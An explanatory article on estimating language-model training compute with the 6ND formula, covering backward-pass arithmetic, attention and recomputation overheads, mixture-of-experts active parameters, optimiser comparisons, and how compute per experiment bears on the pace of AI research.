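# Training compute as a function of parameters and tokens, and partial training runs as experiments in algorithmic research

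## Parameters, tokens and floating-point operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine-learning model. Researchers use it to compare the size of training efforts across models and years, and some regulatory frameworks set thresholds at a fixed amount of it, according to the notes to Epoch AI's public database *Large-scale AI models*. If a developer does not publish the figure for a language model, outsiders can estimate it from the number of parameters in the model and the amount of text used to train it.

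The same arithmetic can be used to estimate how much compute research requires. To find out whether a new training method works, AI researchers usually have to train a model with it, and they mostly use models far smaller than the ones their employers sell. How fast AI can improve with a fixed supply of chips depends partly on how much compute these experiments need and whether better methods reduce that amount.

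### What a language model computes

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. These pieces, called tokens, can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A token in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, averages four characters, according to the investment firm a16z. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

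Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. They start out more or less random. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, nearly all of them in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers.

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. For counting operations, a transformer is a stack of matrix multiplications. The computer first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of numbers. This lookup needs no arithmetic. In a worked example in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, the vector has 1,024 entries. The vector then goes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies it by several matrices.

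A typical layer has seven matrices, according to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. Four belong to the attention part, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and three belong to the feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a simple formula converts the scores into probabilities. A transformer also does other work, such as rescaling vectors and comparing tokens with one another. The rescaling takes so little compute that it can be ignored, and the comparisons take a lot only when the text is long.

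Multiplying a vector of 1,000 numbers by a matrix with 1,000 rows and 4,000 columns uses each of the matrix's 4 million parameters in one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 8 million operations. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP (floating point is the format in which computers store numbers with fractional parts). The rule of two FLOPs per parameter also applies to the whole stack. Running the stack once, from input tokens to output probabilities, is called a forward pass.

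### How training changes the parameters

A model is trained on text in which the next token is already known, so its predictions can be checked. The loss measures the error in these predictions and is usually defined as the mean cross-entropy per token. This is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all positions in the text. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) uses this definition to compare several training methods. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero, and one that spread its probability evenly over Llama 3's vocabulary would have a loss of about 11.8. A loss of 2.94, which comes up again below, corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% on the right token.

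The backward pass follows the forward pass. It works back from the loss through the layers and computes each parameter's gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so together they take about six operations per parameter per token.

A rule called the optimiser then uses the gradients to adjust every parameter slightly in a direction that should lower the loss. Because one update normally covers a large batch of tokens, Epoch AI's guide treats the compute it uses as negligible in most cases. The cycle repeats with the next batch until the model has trained on the planned number of tokens.

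### An amount and a rate

FLOP is an amount of computation, while FLOP/s is a rate, in operations per second. A chip's data sheet gives its peak rate, but the size of a training run is an amount, found by multiplying the rate the hardware actually achieves by the running time. *Transformer Math*, by the research group EleutherAI, equates this product with an estimate based on parameters and tokens, C ≈ τT = 6PD. Here C is the amount of computation, τ is the achieved rate of all the chips together, T is the time in seconds, P is the number of parameters (N in the rest of this text) and D is the number of tokens. *Transformer Math* gives τ in "FLOPs", without "per second", so a reader can easily mistake it for an amount.

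Some authors state compute in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is the work of a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, which Epoch AI rounds to 10^20. Some software tools also count a multiplication plus an addition as one operation, since chips carry out the pair in a single instruction. Epoch AI counts two, as chip makers do when they state peak rates. The factor of six depends on counting two, so a tool that counts one would report half as much compute.

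A frontier run is the largest training run a laboratory makes at a given time. The largest known is xAI's run for Grok 4, a 2025 model, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s would need about 16,000 years to do that much computation. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Its estimates depend on what companies disclose, so there may well have been larger runs since Grok 4's.

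Developers are willing to pay for such growth partly because of scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs that relate loss to parameters, data and compute. As all three grow, the loss falls along a smooth and fairly predictable curve, though each doubling of compute reduces it a little less than the one before. Developers also use these curves to decide how to split compute between model size and data. A 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, known as Chinchilla after the model it introduced, arrived at a ratio of roughly 20 tokens per parameter, and researchers now quote training lengths as multiples of that ratio.

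### An experiment: two runs, two optimisers

An experiment in algorithmic research compares the losses of two models, one trained with a change to one part of the training recipe and one trained without it. The changed part might be the optimiser, for example. AdamW, the standard optimiser for nearly a decade, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to set the size of each parameter's step separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, updates a whole matrix of parameters at a time. It averages the matrix's recent gradients and then evens out the result so that a few directions of change do not dominate the update.

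Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, trained matched models of 1.2 billion parameters with AdamW and Muon, mainly to study whether a model should keep the same optimiser through later stages of training. Each model had the Llama 3 architecture and was trained on about 24 billion tokens of the same data mixture, in 23,042 updates of about a million tokens each. On held-out text, the AdamW model had a loss of 2.9426 and the Muon model 2.8947. The group also tried mixing the two optimisers, choosing one at random for each update. Using Muon for one update in ten lowered the loss to 2.9072, about three quarters of the improvement from using Muon throughout.

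Each of these runs took about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP by the six-operations rule. A machine that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s would finish one in about two days. Training Grok 4 took roughly three million times as much compute.

A difference of 0.048 in loss is easier to interpret as the extra data AdamW would have needed to match Muon. Zhao and colleagues also trained both versions on eight times as many tokens, which lowered the losses to 2.8011 for AdamW and 2.7375 for Muon. Interpolating between the two AdamW results suggests that AdamW needs nearly twice the tokens to match Muon's loss of 2.8947 in the shorter run. Two points are too few for a reliable estimate, though, and a more thorough study found a much smaller advantage. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimisers at four model sizes. To reach the same loss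 as the best of them, AdamW needed about 1.4 times as many tokens at 0.1 billion parameters, and only about 1.1 times as many at 1.2 billion. Zhao and colleagues took their data mixture, model dimensions and AdamW settings from that study, so it is not obvious why the two results differ this much.

Comparing optimisers is difficult partly because it is hard to keep the runs otherwise identical. Each optimiser has its own settings, above all the learning rate, which governs the size of the steps, and the best values for one can be poor for another. Wen and colleagues took a widely copied AdamW recipe for a model of 100 million parameters, retuned only the learning rate, and got up to a twofold speed-up. Many new optimisers had been credited with gains of that size over the untuned version. A fair experiment therefore keeps the model, data and budget the same and tunes both optimisers with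 equal effort. It also has to run to the end, because the two loss curves can cross late in training, as the learning rate comes down.

The result of a comparison between optimisers can also depend on whether the budget is measured in data or in running time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two small language models, of 17.7 and 33.6 million parameters, and two image classifiers. They gave both optimisers the same starting parameters and the same order of data, and repeated each comparison with five random seeds. Muon reached the lower test loss in all 20 pairs when given the same amount of data, but AdamW did better on both language models when given the same running time. The Muon update took more than half of the training time on their single GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual chip for this work), while AdamW's took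 less than a tenth. The six-operations rule leaves out the update, so it would assign both runs the same compute even though the Muon run took more than twice as long. This slowdown is mostly due to the tiny models and unoptimised code. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a proper implementation kept the extra computation per step under 10%.

The result has held up at larger scale. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in the Nvidia study *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, trained models with 8 to 72 billion parameters on trillions of tokens, and Muon consistently beat AdamW. By the time that study appeared, several developers had adopted Muon for their main runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2 among the models trained with it. Kimi K2's run covered 15.5 trillion tokens. Improvements found in small experiments can therefore carry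 over to very large runs, although the size of the gain may change.

### Two claims

Training compute, C, can be estimated as six times the number of parameters, N, times the number of tokens, D, or C ≈ 6ND. C is a count of arithmetic operations, and the open questions are which parameters and which tokens to include.

The second claim models a research experiment as a partial run, a fraction f of a full training run. The experiment takes f × C₀ / A compute, where C₀ is the compute the full run would have taken with the methods of some reference date, and A is algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better methods have since cut the compute needed for a given level of performance. If f is 1% and A is 2, an experiment that used to take 1% of C₀ now takes 0.5%, so the same chips can run two experiments in the time one used to take.

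OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* (2020) described gains in algorithmic efficiency as speeding up later research somewhat as extra compute would. In the Forethought research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson claimed more specifically that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a fixed level of capability. He also raised the objection that the experiments that matter may be the ones close in size to the largest runs, each using, say, 1% of a laboratory's compute. Better algorithms would not let a laboratory run more of those on the same chips.

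If AI systems take over AI research, the supply of researchers could grow much faster than the supply of chips, and the pace of progress would depend heavily on how many useful experiments a fixed stock of chips can support. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that such a feedback loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one through better software alone. A forecaster who thinks the compute needed per experiment will not fall has reason to give a lower probability.

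## Why training takes about six operations per parameter per token

The six in C ≈ 6ND comes from three matrix products, each of which takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. Training performs these products for each weight matrix and each token, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Nearly all of a language model's parameters are weights in these matrices, so the forward pass takes about 2N operations per token and the backward pass takes about 4N.

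### One small matrix

Suppose a matrix W has rows (2, 1, 3) and (1, 4, 2). Its six weights turn a vector of three numbers into a vector of two. Suppose also that the earlier layers output the vector x = (1, 2, 3).

In the forward pass, the computer multiplies each row by x, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The first output is 2×1 + 1×2 + 3×3 = 13, and the second is 1×1 + 4×2 + 2×3 = 15. This takes six multiplications and four additions, since adding three numbers takes two additions. The usual convention is to count one addition per weight, which would be six here, but the difference is negligible in a matrix with thousands of columns.

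The two outputs, 13 and 15, pass through the later layers and eventually produce a loss. The backward pass then works back through those layers to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each output. Suppose this gradient is g = (2, −1). A small rise in the first output would raise the loss by twice the size of that rise, and a small rise in the second would lower the loss by the size of that rise. The computer must then calculate two things from g.

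One thing the backward pass computes is the gradient of each weight, which the optimiser needs. The weight in the top right corner multiplied an input of 3. Raising that weight by 0.001 would raise the first output by 0.003. The gradient at that output is 2, so the loss would rise by 0.006, and the weight's gradient is 2×3 = 6. Each weight's gradient is the gradient at its output times the input it multiplied, so six weights take six multiplications. One update covers many tokens, so the computer also adds each token's gradients to a running total, which takes one addition per weight for each token.

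The other is the gradient of the inputs. Since x holds the previous layer's outputs, we need their gradient to compute that layer's gradients, just as we needed g for W. The first input affects both outputs, through the weights 2 and 1, so its gradient is 2×2 + 1×(−1) = 3. The same calculation gives −2 for the second input and 4 for the third. This again takes six multiplications and, by the convention, six additions.

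The table lists the three products in the form used in *OptPipe* (2025), a paper on scheduling training across GPUs. The raised T means that rows and columns swap places.

| Product | Formula | Result | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Wx | (13, 15) | 12 |
| Gradient of the weights | gxᵀ | (2, 4, 6) and (−1, −2, −3) | 12 |
| Gradient of the inputs | Wᵀg | (3, −2, 4) | 12 |

The total is 36 operations for six weights, or six per weight. *How To Scale Your Model* gives the same derivation for a matrix of any size and a batch of tokens. Each of the three products takes two operations per weight per token.

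The two backward products can be computed at different times. The layer before W needs the gradient of its outputs before it can start its own backward pass, but the gradient of the weights is not needed until the optimiser's update. *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (Qi, Wan et al., 2024) splits the backward pass this way in models whose layers are spread over several GPUs, and computes the weight gradients when a GPU would otherwise be idle. Training ran up to 23% faster with similar memory use and up to 31% faster with more memory, and the losses were identical to the last bit.

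### Measuring the ratio

In an Epoch AI study, Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla worked out that the backward pass should take between one and three times as many operations as the forward pass, and usually about twice as many. They then counted operations with Nvidia's profiler pyprof, which records what a program does as it runs.

The ratio of backward to forward computation approaches 1:1 when most of the computation happens in the first layer. No layer comes before it, so the backward pass can skip the gradient of its inputs and compute only the gradient of its weights. Hobbhahn and Sevilla's example was a network for images of 224 by 224 pixels with more than 99.9% of its weights in the first layer. Its ratio approached 1:1 with large batches.

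The ratio of backward to forward operations reaches 3:1 only with small batches and a network that has most of its weights in the later layers. The study counts the weight update as part of the backward pass. With stochastic gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, the update takes two operations per weight: multiplying the gradient by the learning rate and adding the result to the weight. If the batch holds a single example, the update takes as many operations as another forward pass, so the backward pass takes six operations per weight and the forward pass takes two. As the batch grows, each update covers more examples and the ratio falls towards 2:1.

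Neither exception applies to training a large language model. The first layer of a transformer needs the gradient of its inputs because they come from a table of parameters that training also adjusts. Batches contain hundreds of thousands or millions of tokens.

The measurements are weaker evidence for the 2:1 ratio than the algebra is. The profiler counted some operations twice and missed others, and Hobbhahn and Sevilla corrected the errors they could identify. Several image networks still departed from 2:1. Hobbhahn and Sevilla attributed this to undercounting by the profiler, but wrote that they could not rule out a mistake. These corrections depend on knowing what the count should have been, so the test is not fully independent of the theory. The three products above would be enough to establish the ratio without the measurements.

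### Kaplan's formula and GPT-3

Later papers usually credit the formula to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 OpenAI paper by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues. The paper gives the formula as C ≈ 6NBS, where B is the number of tokens in a batch and S is the number of updates. B times S is the number of tokens processed, written D here.

The parameter count N can be estimated from the shape of a layer. If the vectors have width d, the attention part of a standard layer has four d × d matrices, and the feed-forward part has two matrices, one that widens the vector to 4d and one that brings it back to d. (Many newer models have a third feed-forward matrix, for a total of seven matrices per layer.) The standard layer therefore has 4d² + 8d² = 12d² weights, so N is about 12 × layers × d².

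GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which makes 173.9 billion weights. The table of token vectors adds another 0.6 billion and a small table for positions adds a little more, for a total of 174.6 billion, usually rounded to 175 billion. OpenAI trained the model on 300 billion tokens. The estimate is then:

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives the model's training compute as 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days. The small difference comes from rounding the number of parameters. The match isn't evidence for the formula, because OpenAI used the same one. It counted two operations per parameter per token and multiplied by three to account for the backward pass.

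*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022), by Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues at Nvidia, counts all the matrix products in a transformer, including the comparisons between tokens, which 6ND leaves out. For a model of GPT-3's shape and training length, its formula gives about 3.23 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 3% more than the published figure.

N must count only the parameters that act on each token. OpenAI's table uses three operations per parameter per token for Google's T5 models, instead of six, because each token goes through only half of the model, either the encoder that reads the input or the decoder that writes the output. In a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of active parameters.

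The formula is still the standard estimate. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies it to a set of Qwen3 models because all their parameters outside the embeddings act on every token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how Epoch fills in its database, gives the same rule. Epoch prefers it to estimates from hardware and running time, which usually require a guess about how fully the chips were used.

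### The optimiser, the embeddings and normalisation

Some of the operations that 6ND omits add very little compute, including the optimiser's update to the parameters. Hobbhahn and Sevilla estimate that an update takes about 18 operations per parameter in Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives. That is three times as many as training on one token takes, but the update happens only once per batch. GPT-3's batches held 3.2 million tokens, so the forward and backward passes took about 19 million operations per parameter between updates, and each update added roughly one part in a million to that.

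Normalisation, which rescales vectors between the matrix multiplications, also adds a negligible number of operations. Its operation count grows with the width of the vector, while that of the matrix multiplications grows with the square of the width. Even at ten operations per entry, the two normalisations in a GPT-3 layer would add less than 0.01% to the operations in the layer's forward pass.

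They take up a larger share of the time, because the chip has to move a lot of data for very little arithmetic. Korthikanti and colleagues timed one layer of a model with 22 billion parameters, split over eight GPUs. Usually, every GPU repeats the normalisation and the dropout (which sets some values to zero at random). Dividing this work among the GPUs cut the forward pass from 7.7 to 7.2 milliseconds. Even a nearly exact count of operations can therefore be a poor guide to how long each part of the computation takes.

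A model only looks up rows in its input embedding table, but it uses its output table, which is the same size, in a matrix product. *NITP* (2026) therefore counts zero operations for the input table and six per entry for the output table. Some models, including GPT-3, use a single table for both, in which case it makes sense to count that table once in N. When the tables are separate, the input table adds parameters but no matrix products.

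Whether to count the table of token vectors hardly matters for a large model such as GPT-3, where the table holds about 0.4% of the parameters. It matters more for the smallest model in the GPT-3 series, which has about 39 million of its 125 million parameters (31%) in the table. Training that model takes 2.25 × 10^20 FLOP if the table is counted and about 1.5 × 10^20 if it isn't. Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings out of both the parameter count N and the compute C, while the Chinchilla study counted all parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines how this difference affected the two groups' scaling laws.

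### Attention over the context

The matrix products described so far treat each token separately. In attention, the model also scores each token against other tokens in the context, the text it can draw on, and uses the scores to take a weighted average of vectors from those tokens. Both steps are matrix products, but 6ND omits them because they involve no parameters. The number of operations they take per token grows with the length of the context.

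Kaplan and colleagues put the forward pass at 2N + 2 × layers × context length × width. Since N is about 12 × layers × width², the second term is larger or smaller relative to the first according to a simple ratio:

extra compute for attention ≈ context length / (12 × width)

The ratio is the same for training as for the forward pass alone. Each attention product multiplies two sets of computed values, and the backward pass computes gradients for both, so training takes three times the compute of the forward pass, as it does for a weight matrix. Qi and colleagues count all of this backward work under the gradient of the inputs, since attention has no weights.

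GPT-3 was trained with a context of 2,048 tokens, so attention adds 2,048 / (12 × 12,288), or about 1.4%, to the compute. OpenAI left attention out of its published figure because attention typically took less than 10% of the compute in the models the company was analysing. In alternating layers, GPT-3 also used a form of attention that takes less compute because each token draws only on nearby ones. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) dropped this feature, citing its negligible compute savings in models with more than 100 billion parameters.

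At the same width but with a context of 128,000 tokens, attention adds about 87%, so the formula would miss nearly half of the total. But this correction applies only to tokens processed at that length. If a run used 128,000-token contexts for the last tenth of its tokens and 2,048-token contexts for the rest, attention would add about 10% overall.

Other authors arrive at higher figures. Korthikanti and colleagues get twice Kaplan's ratio, because they count a score for every pair of tokens in the context. A token in a language model can draw only on the tokens before it, which on average make up half of the context, and Kaplan's ratio is what remains if the program skips the other half. *How To Scale Your Model* also counts every pair, but it compares the result with a larger layer, one with a third feed-forward matrix of the same size as the other two. For models as wide as GPT-3, the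 three counts give:

| Count | Extra compute for attention | Context of 2,048 | Context of 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | context / (12 × width) | 1.4% | 87% |
| *How To Scale Your Model* | context / (8 × width) | 2.1% | 130% |
| Korthikanti and colleagues | context / (6 × width) | 2.8% | 174% |

Because the width is in the denominator, attention's share of the compute is largest in narrow models, which researchers use for most experiments. The Chinchilla study, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), compared a detailed count with 6ND for six models. The detailed count was 1.10 times 6ND for a model with 305 million parameters and 0.99 times 6ND for one with 6.8 billion, and the study described the differences as very small. Both counts assume that the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass, so the comparison tests only the effect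 of the terms that 6ND omits.

The differences for small models are probably larger than that. The study describes its count as including the output layer, but the published model shapes, with a context of 2,048 tokens, reproduce all six ratios only if the output layer is left out. Including it raises the ratio to about 1.2 for the 305-million-parameter model and about 1.3 for the smallest, which has 73 million parameters, but the ratio for the largest stays close to 1. An error of 20% or 30% doesn't matter when comparing two runs of the same shape and context length, because both are off by the same factor. It can mislead when the runs differ in width or context, or when the experiment changes attention itself.

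### Recomputing activations

The formula counts the operations that training requires, but the hardware often performs more. In the small example, computing the gradient of the weights required x, the input from the forward pass. Computing the gradient for each matrix in the model likewise requires that matrix's input, so the values computed in the forward pass, called activations, have to stay in memory until the backward pass uses them.

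Storing a large model's activations takes a lot of memory. *How To Scale Your Model* gives the example of a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192, trained on batches of 4 million tokens. Storing all its activations would take about 84 terabytes. The larger version of Nvidia's A100, a GPU widely used for training in the early 2020s, holds 80 gigabytes, so the activations would fill more than a thousand of them.

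The usual remedy is to store only the input to each layer. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the computer runs that layer's forward pass again to recompute the other activations. Doing this for the whole model adds one forward pass, or 2ND, which brings the operations performed to about 8ND. As EleutherAI notes, a full extra forward pass is the upper limit, and recomputing only some of the activations takes fewer operations.

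In theory, full recomputation adds a third to the number of operations. When Korthikanti and colleagues timed it on one layer of their 22-billion-parameter model, it increased the combined time of the forward and backward passes by 39%, from 19.6 to 27.2 milliseconds. The increase was more than a third because the backward pass has twice as many operations as the forward pass but took only about one and a half times as long, since the GPUs exchanged data while they computed the weight gradients.

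The same team avoided most of this extra computation by recomputing only the part of each layer that produces the attention scores between tokens. These scores take up a lot of memory but need relatively little arithmetic. For GPT-3, this saves 70% of the memory for activations and adds only 2.7% to the operations. In the timed layer, the slowdown fell from 39% to 7%, and to 4% once the team also divided the normalisation among the GPUs.

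Some attention programs now recompute activations as part of the backward pass. *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026) describes one for single-cell biology models and puts the backward pass of attention at 2.5 times the forward pass. Computing gradients accounts for 2 times the forward pass, and recomputing activations accounts for the other 0.5.

Korthikanti and colleagues distinguish between model FLOPs, which depend only on the model and the data, and hardware FLOPs, which the chips actually perform. Training compute normally means model FLOPs. Recomputing values instead of storing them saves memory but doesn't improve the model. A run like GPT-3's requires 3.15 × 10^23 model FLOPs with or without recomputation, but with full recomputation the chips would perform about 4.2 × 10^23, so using the hardware figure would overstate training compute by a third.

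## Dense models and mixture-of-experts models

The 6ND estimate assumes that a model is dense, meaning that every parameter multiplies every token exactly once in each forward pass. GPT-3 and the Llama 3 models are dense, apart from their input embeddings, so N is their published size. Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design instead, and a model of this kind doesn't use most of its parameters for any given token. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), by researchers at the Chinese company Tencent, calls this design the consensus approach for large language models.

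### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A mixture-of-experts layer keeps the attention part of an ordinary transformer layer but replaces the feed-forward part with many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts. A small matrix called the router scores every expert for each token, and only the experts with the highest scores process that token.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 58 of its 61 layers have 256 such experts each, plus a shared expert that processes every token. The router multiplies the token's vector, which has 7,168 entries, by a matrix with one row per expert, and converts each result to a score between 0 and 1. The eight highest-scoring experts and the shared expert then process the vector. The layer adds up the nine outputs, weighting the output of each of the eight by that expert's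 share of the eight experts' combined score.

Training also has to keep the experts about equally busy, because otherwise a few would get most of the tokens while the chips holding the others sat idle. DeepSeek-V3's training program therefore adds a small correction to each expert's score when it selects the top eight. After every update it lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

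*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists the parameters in each layer. Each expert has three matrices totaling 44 million parameters, so the 257 experts in a layer have 11.3 billion. Each token goes through only nine experts, which have 396 million parameters in total. The feed-forward part of each of the model's first three layers, which are dense, also has 396 million. A mixture-of-experts layer therefore takes almost the same computation per token as a dense layer, although it has about 29 times as many feed-forward parameters.

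An expert that doesn't process a token contributes nothing to the loss on that token, so the backward pass skips it too. All three matrix products from the previous section disappear for the idle experts, and the active ones still take six operations per parameter. The formula becomes:

C ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Epoch AI applies the same rule in its database, counting only the active experts.

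### DeepSeek-V3 and its successors

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. The active count is roughly the sum of 35.6 billion parameters in attention and the active experts across 61 layers, 0.1 billion in the routers, and 0.9 billion in each of the input and output tables. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) leaves embeddings out of the active count, which would lower DeepSeek-V3's count by about 5%.

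DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about 18 times the correct figure. DeepSeek-V3 would then appear to have taken about an eighth of the compute of Grok 4, when it took less than 1%.

The gap between the two counts has since grown. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their parameters.

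| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Error from using the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 18 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 22 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 33 times |

V4-Pro took about three times as much compute to train as V3, mostly because DeepSeek trained it on more than twice as many tokens. It has only a third more active parameters.

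The active parameter count can also vary within a single model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses 8 billion parameters per token when it reads a prompt and 16 billion when it writes a reply. Most prompt tokens can skip much of the second half of the network because the model doesn't have to predict anything from them. Training needs a prediction at every position, so 16 billion is presumably the right value for N in 6ND. With 45 trillion tokens, training compute comes to about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The model also has 196 billion parameters in lookup tables, which add a lot to its size but very little arithmetic.

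### What the corrected formula leaves out

Routing takes very little compute. DeepSeek-V3's router has 1.8 million parameters per layer, less than 0.5% of the active parameters in the experts. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) counted 14 operations per router parameter instead of six and still found the router's compute small enough to ignore. They also compared 6 × active parameters × tokens with a count of all the main operations in the model. The two were close at every level of sparsity, and closer for larger models.

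Attention over the context adds proportionally more computation in DeepSeek-V3 than in a dense model of similar total size. DeepSeek-V3 trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, and comparing each token with the earlier ones adds about 14% to the operations. The same method gave 1.4% for GPT-3. The figure is higher for DeepSeek-V3 because its context was twice as long, its attention is wider, and each of its layers has only a third as many active parameters as a GPT-3 layer.

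Idle experts still take up memory. At two bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's weights fill about 1.3 terabytes, while a dense model with 37 billion parameters would need 74 gigabytes. Training also has to store gradients and the optimiser's running averages for all the experts. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) points out that, in general, adding experts increases memory use but barely increases compute.

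Because no single chip can hold all the experts, the chips have to send tokens to one another. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, and limited each token to experts in at most four of those servers. Even so, communication would have taken about as long as computation. DeepSeek avoided most of this delay by scheduling one batch's communication during another's computation. Splitting the backward pass in two, as Qi and colleagues had done, helped make this overlap possible.

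*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) estimates how much memory and communication matter. The three Amazon researchers fitted a formula for loss to about 150 training runs and combined it with a model of how fast a cluster would train each design. For a fixed number of operations, the predicted loss kept falling as sparsity rose, up to the sparsest designs their data covered. But on 512 GPUs, the sparsest design in their comparison took 1.70 times as long per operation as the densest. When they included memory and communication, the best designs left between about 91.5% and 96.3% of parameters inactive. DeepSeek-V3, at 94.5%, is inside that range, and V4-Pro, at 96.9%, is just above it. The range depends on the cluster's chips and software.

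The group then trained four of the designs, including one with 5.6 billion active parameters out of 126 billion and one with 8.5 billion out of 250 billion. When Sarkar and colleagues plotted loss against operations, the smaller of these two models had the lower loss for much of the run. When they plotted it against hardware time, the larger model overtook it much earlier, because it used the chips more efficiently. The differences in loss were small, and the team presents the result as an early validation. Still, as with Muon and AdamW in the tests by Akhtar and colleagues, the ranking can depend on how the budget is measured.

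### How much dense compute a sparse model matches

Inactive parameters take up memory, but they are worth including because they lower the loss. Abnar and colleagues trained models in which 0% to 98% of the experts were inactive for each token, using compute budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP. At every budget, sparser models reached a lower loss if the total number of parameters could grow. As sparsity increased, the best total number of parameters rose and the best number of active parameters fell.

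Their curves also suggest that a model that uses one expert in eight roughly matches a dense model trained with three times as much compute. With one expert in 32, the factor is about six. To get the full benefit, the sparse models need more tokens per active parameter than dense models do, about three times as many in the first case and six times as many in the second. A sparse model has more parameters to fit to the data, and since each token takes fewer operations, the same compute budget covers more tokens.

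Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, measured the exchange rate directly. They trained more than 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, and defined "efficiency leverage" as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute a sparse model needs. For a budget of 10^22 FLOP and experts of about the best size, their fitted formula gives:

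| Share of experts active | Dense compute matched |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 times |
| 25% | 2.4 times |
| 12.5% | 3.6 times |
| 6.25% | 5.2 times |
| 3.1% | 7.2 times |

These values assume base-10 logarithms for compute and base-2 logarithms for expert size, which reproduces the published figure of just over seven for the last row. They agree fairly well with the results of Abnar and colleagues, given that the two groups used different data and designs. Tian's group also fitted how best to divide compute between model size and data. Their fits imply that, again at 10^22 FLOP, a model with 7.8% of its experts active should be trained on about 3.2 times as many tokens per unit of per-token compute as a dense model.

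That budget is well above the 3 × 10^20 FLOP maximum of the main experiments, so Tian and colleagues tested the prediction with a larger run. They trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters out of 17.5 billion, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model finished with a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on a set of benchmarks, with about a seventh of the compute. This is good evidence for the formula at around 5 × 10^21 FLOP, but much weaker evidence for frontier runs, which are about 100,000 times as large.

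The leverage also depends on the compute budget. For the design in the last row, the formula gives about 4.6 at 10^20 FLOP and 7.2 at 10^22. This can be consistent with Abnar and colleagues' finding that sparsity lowered the loss by about the same amount at every budget. The curve of loss against compute flattens as compute grows, so at larger budgets a dense model needs a larger multiple of its compute to match the same drop in loss.

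### Cost and capacity

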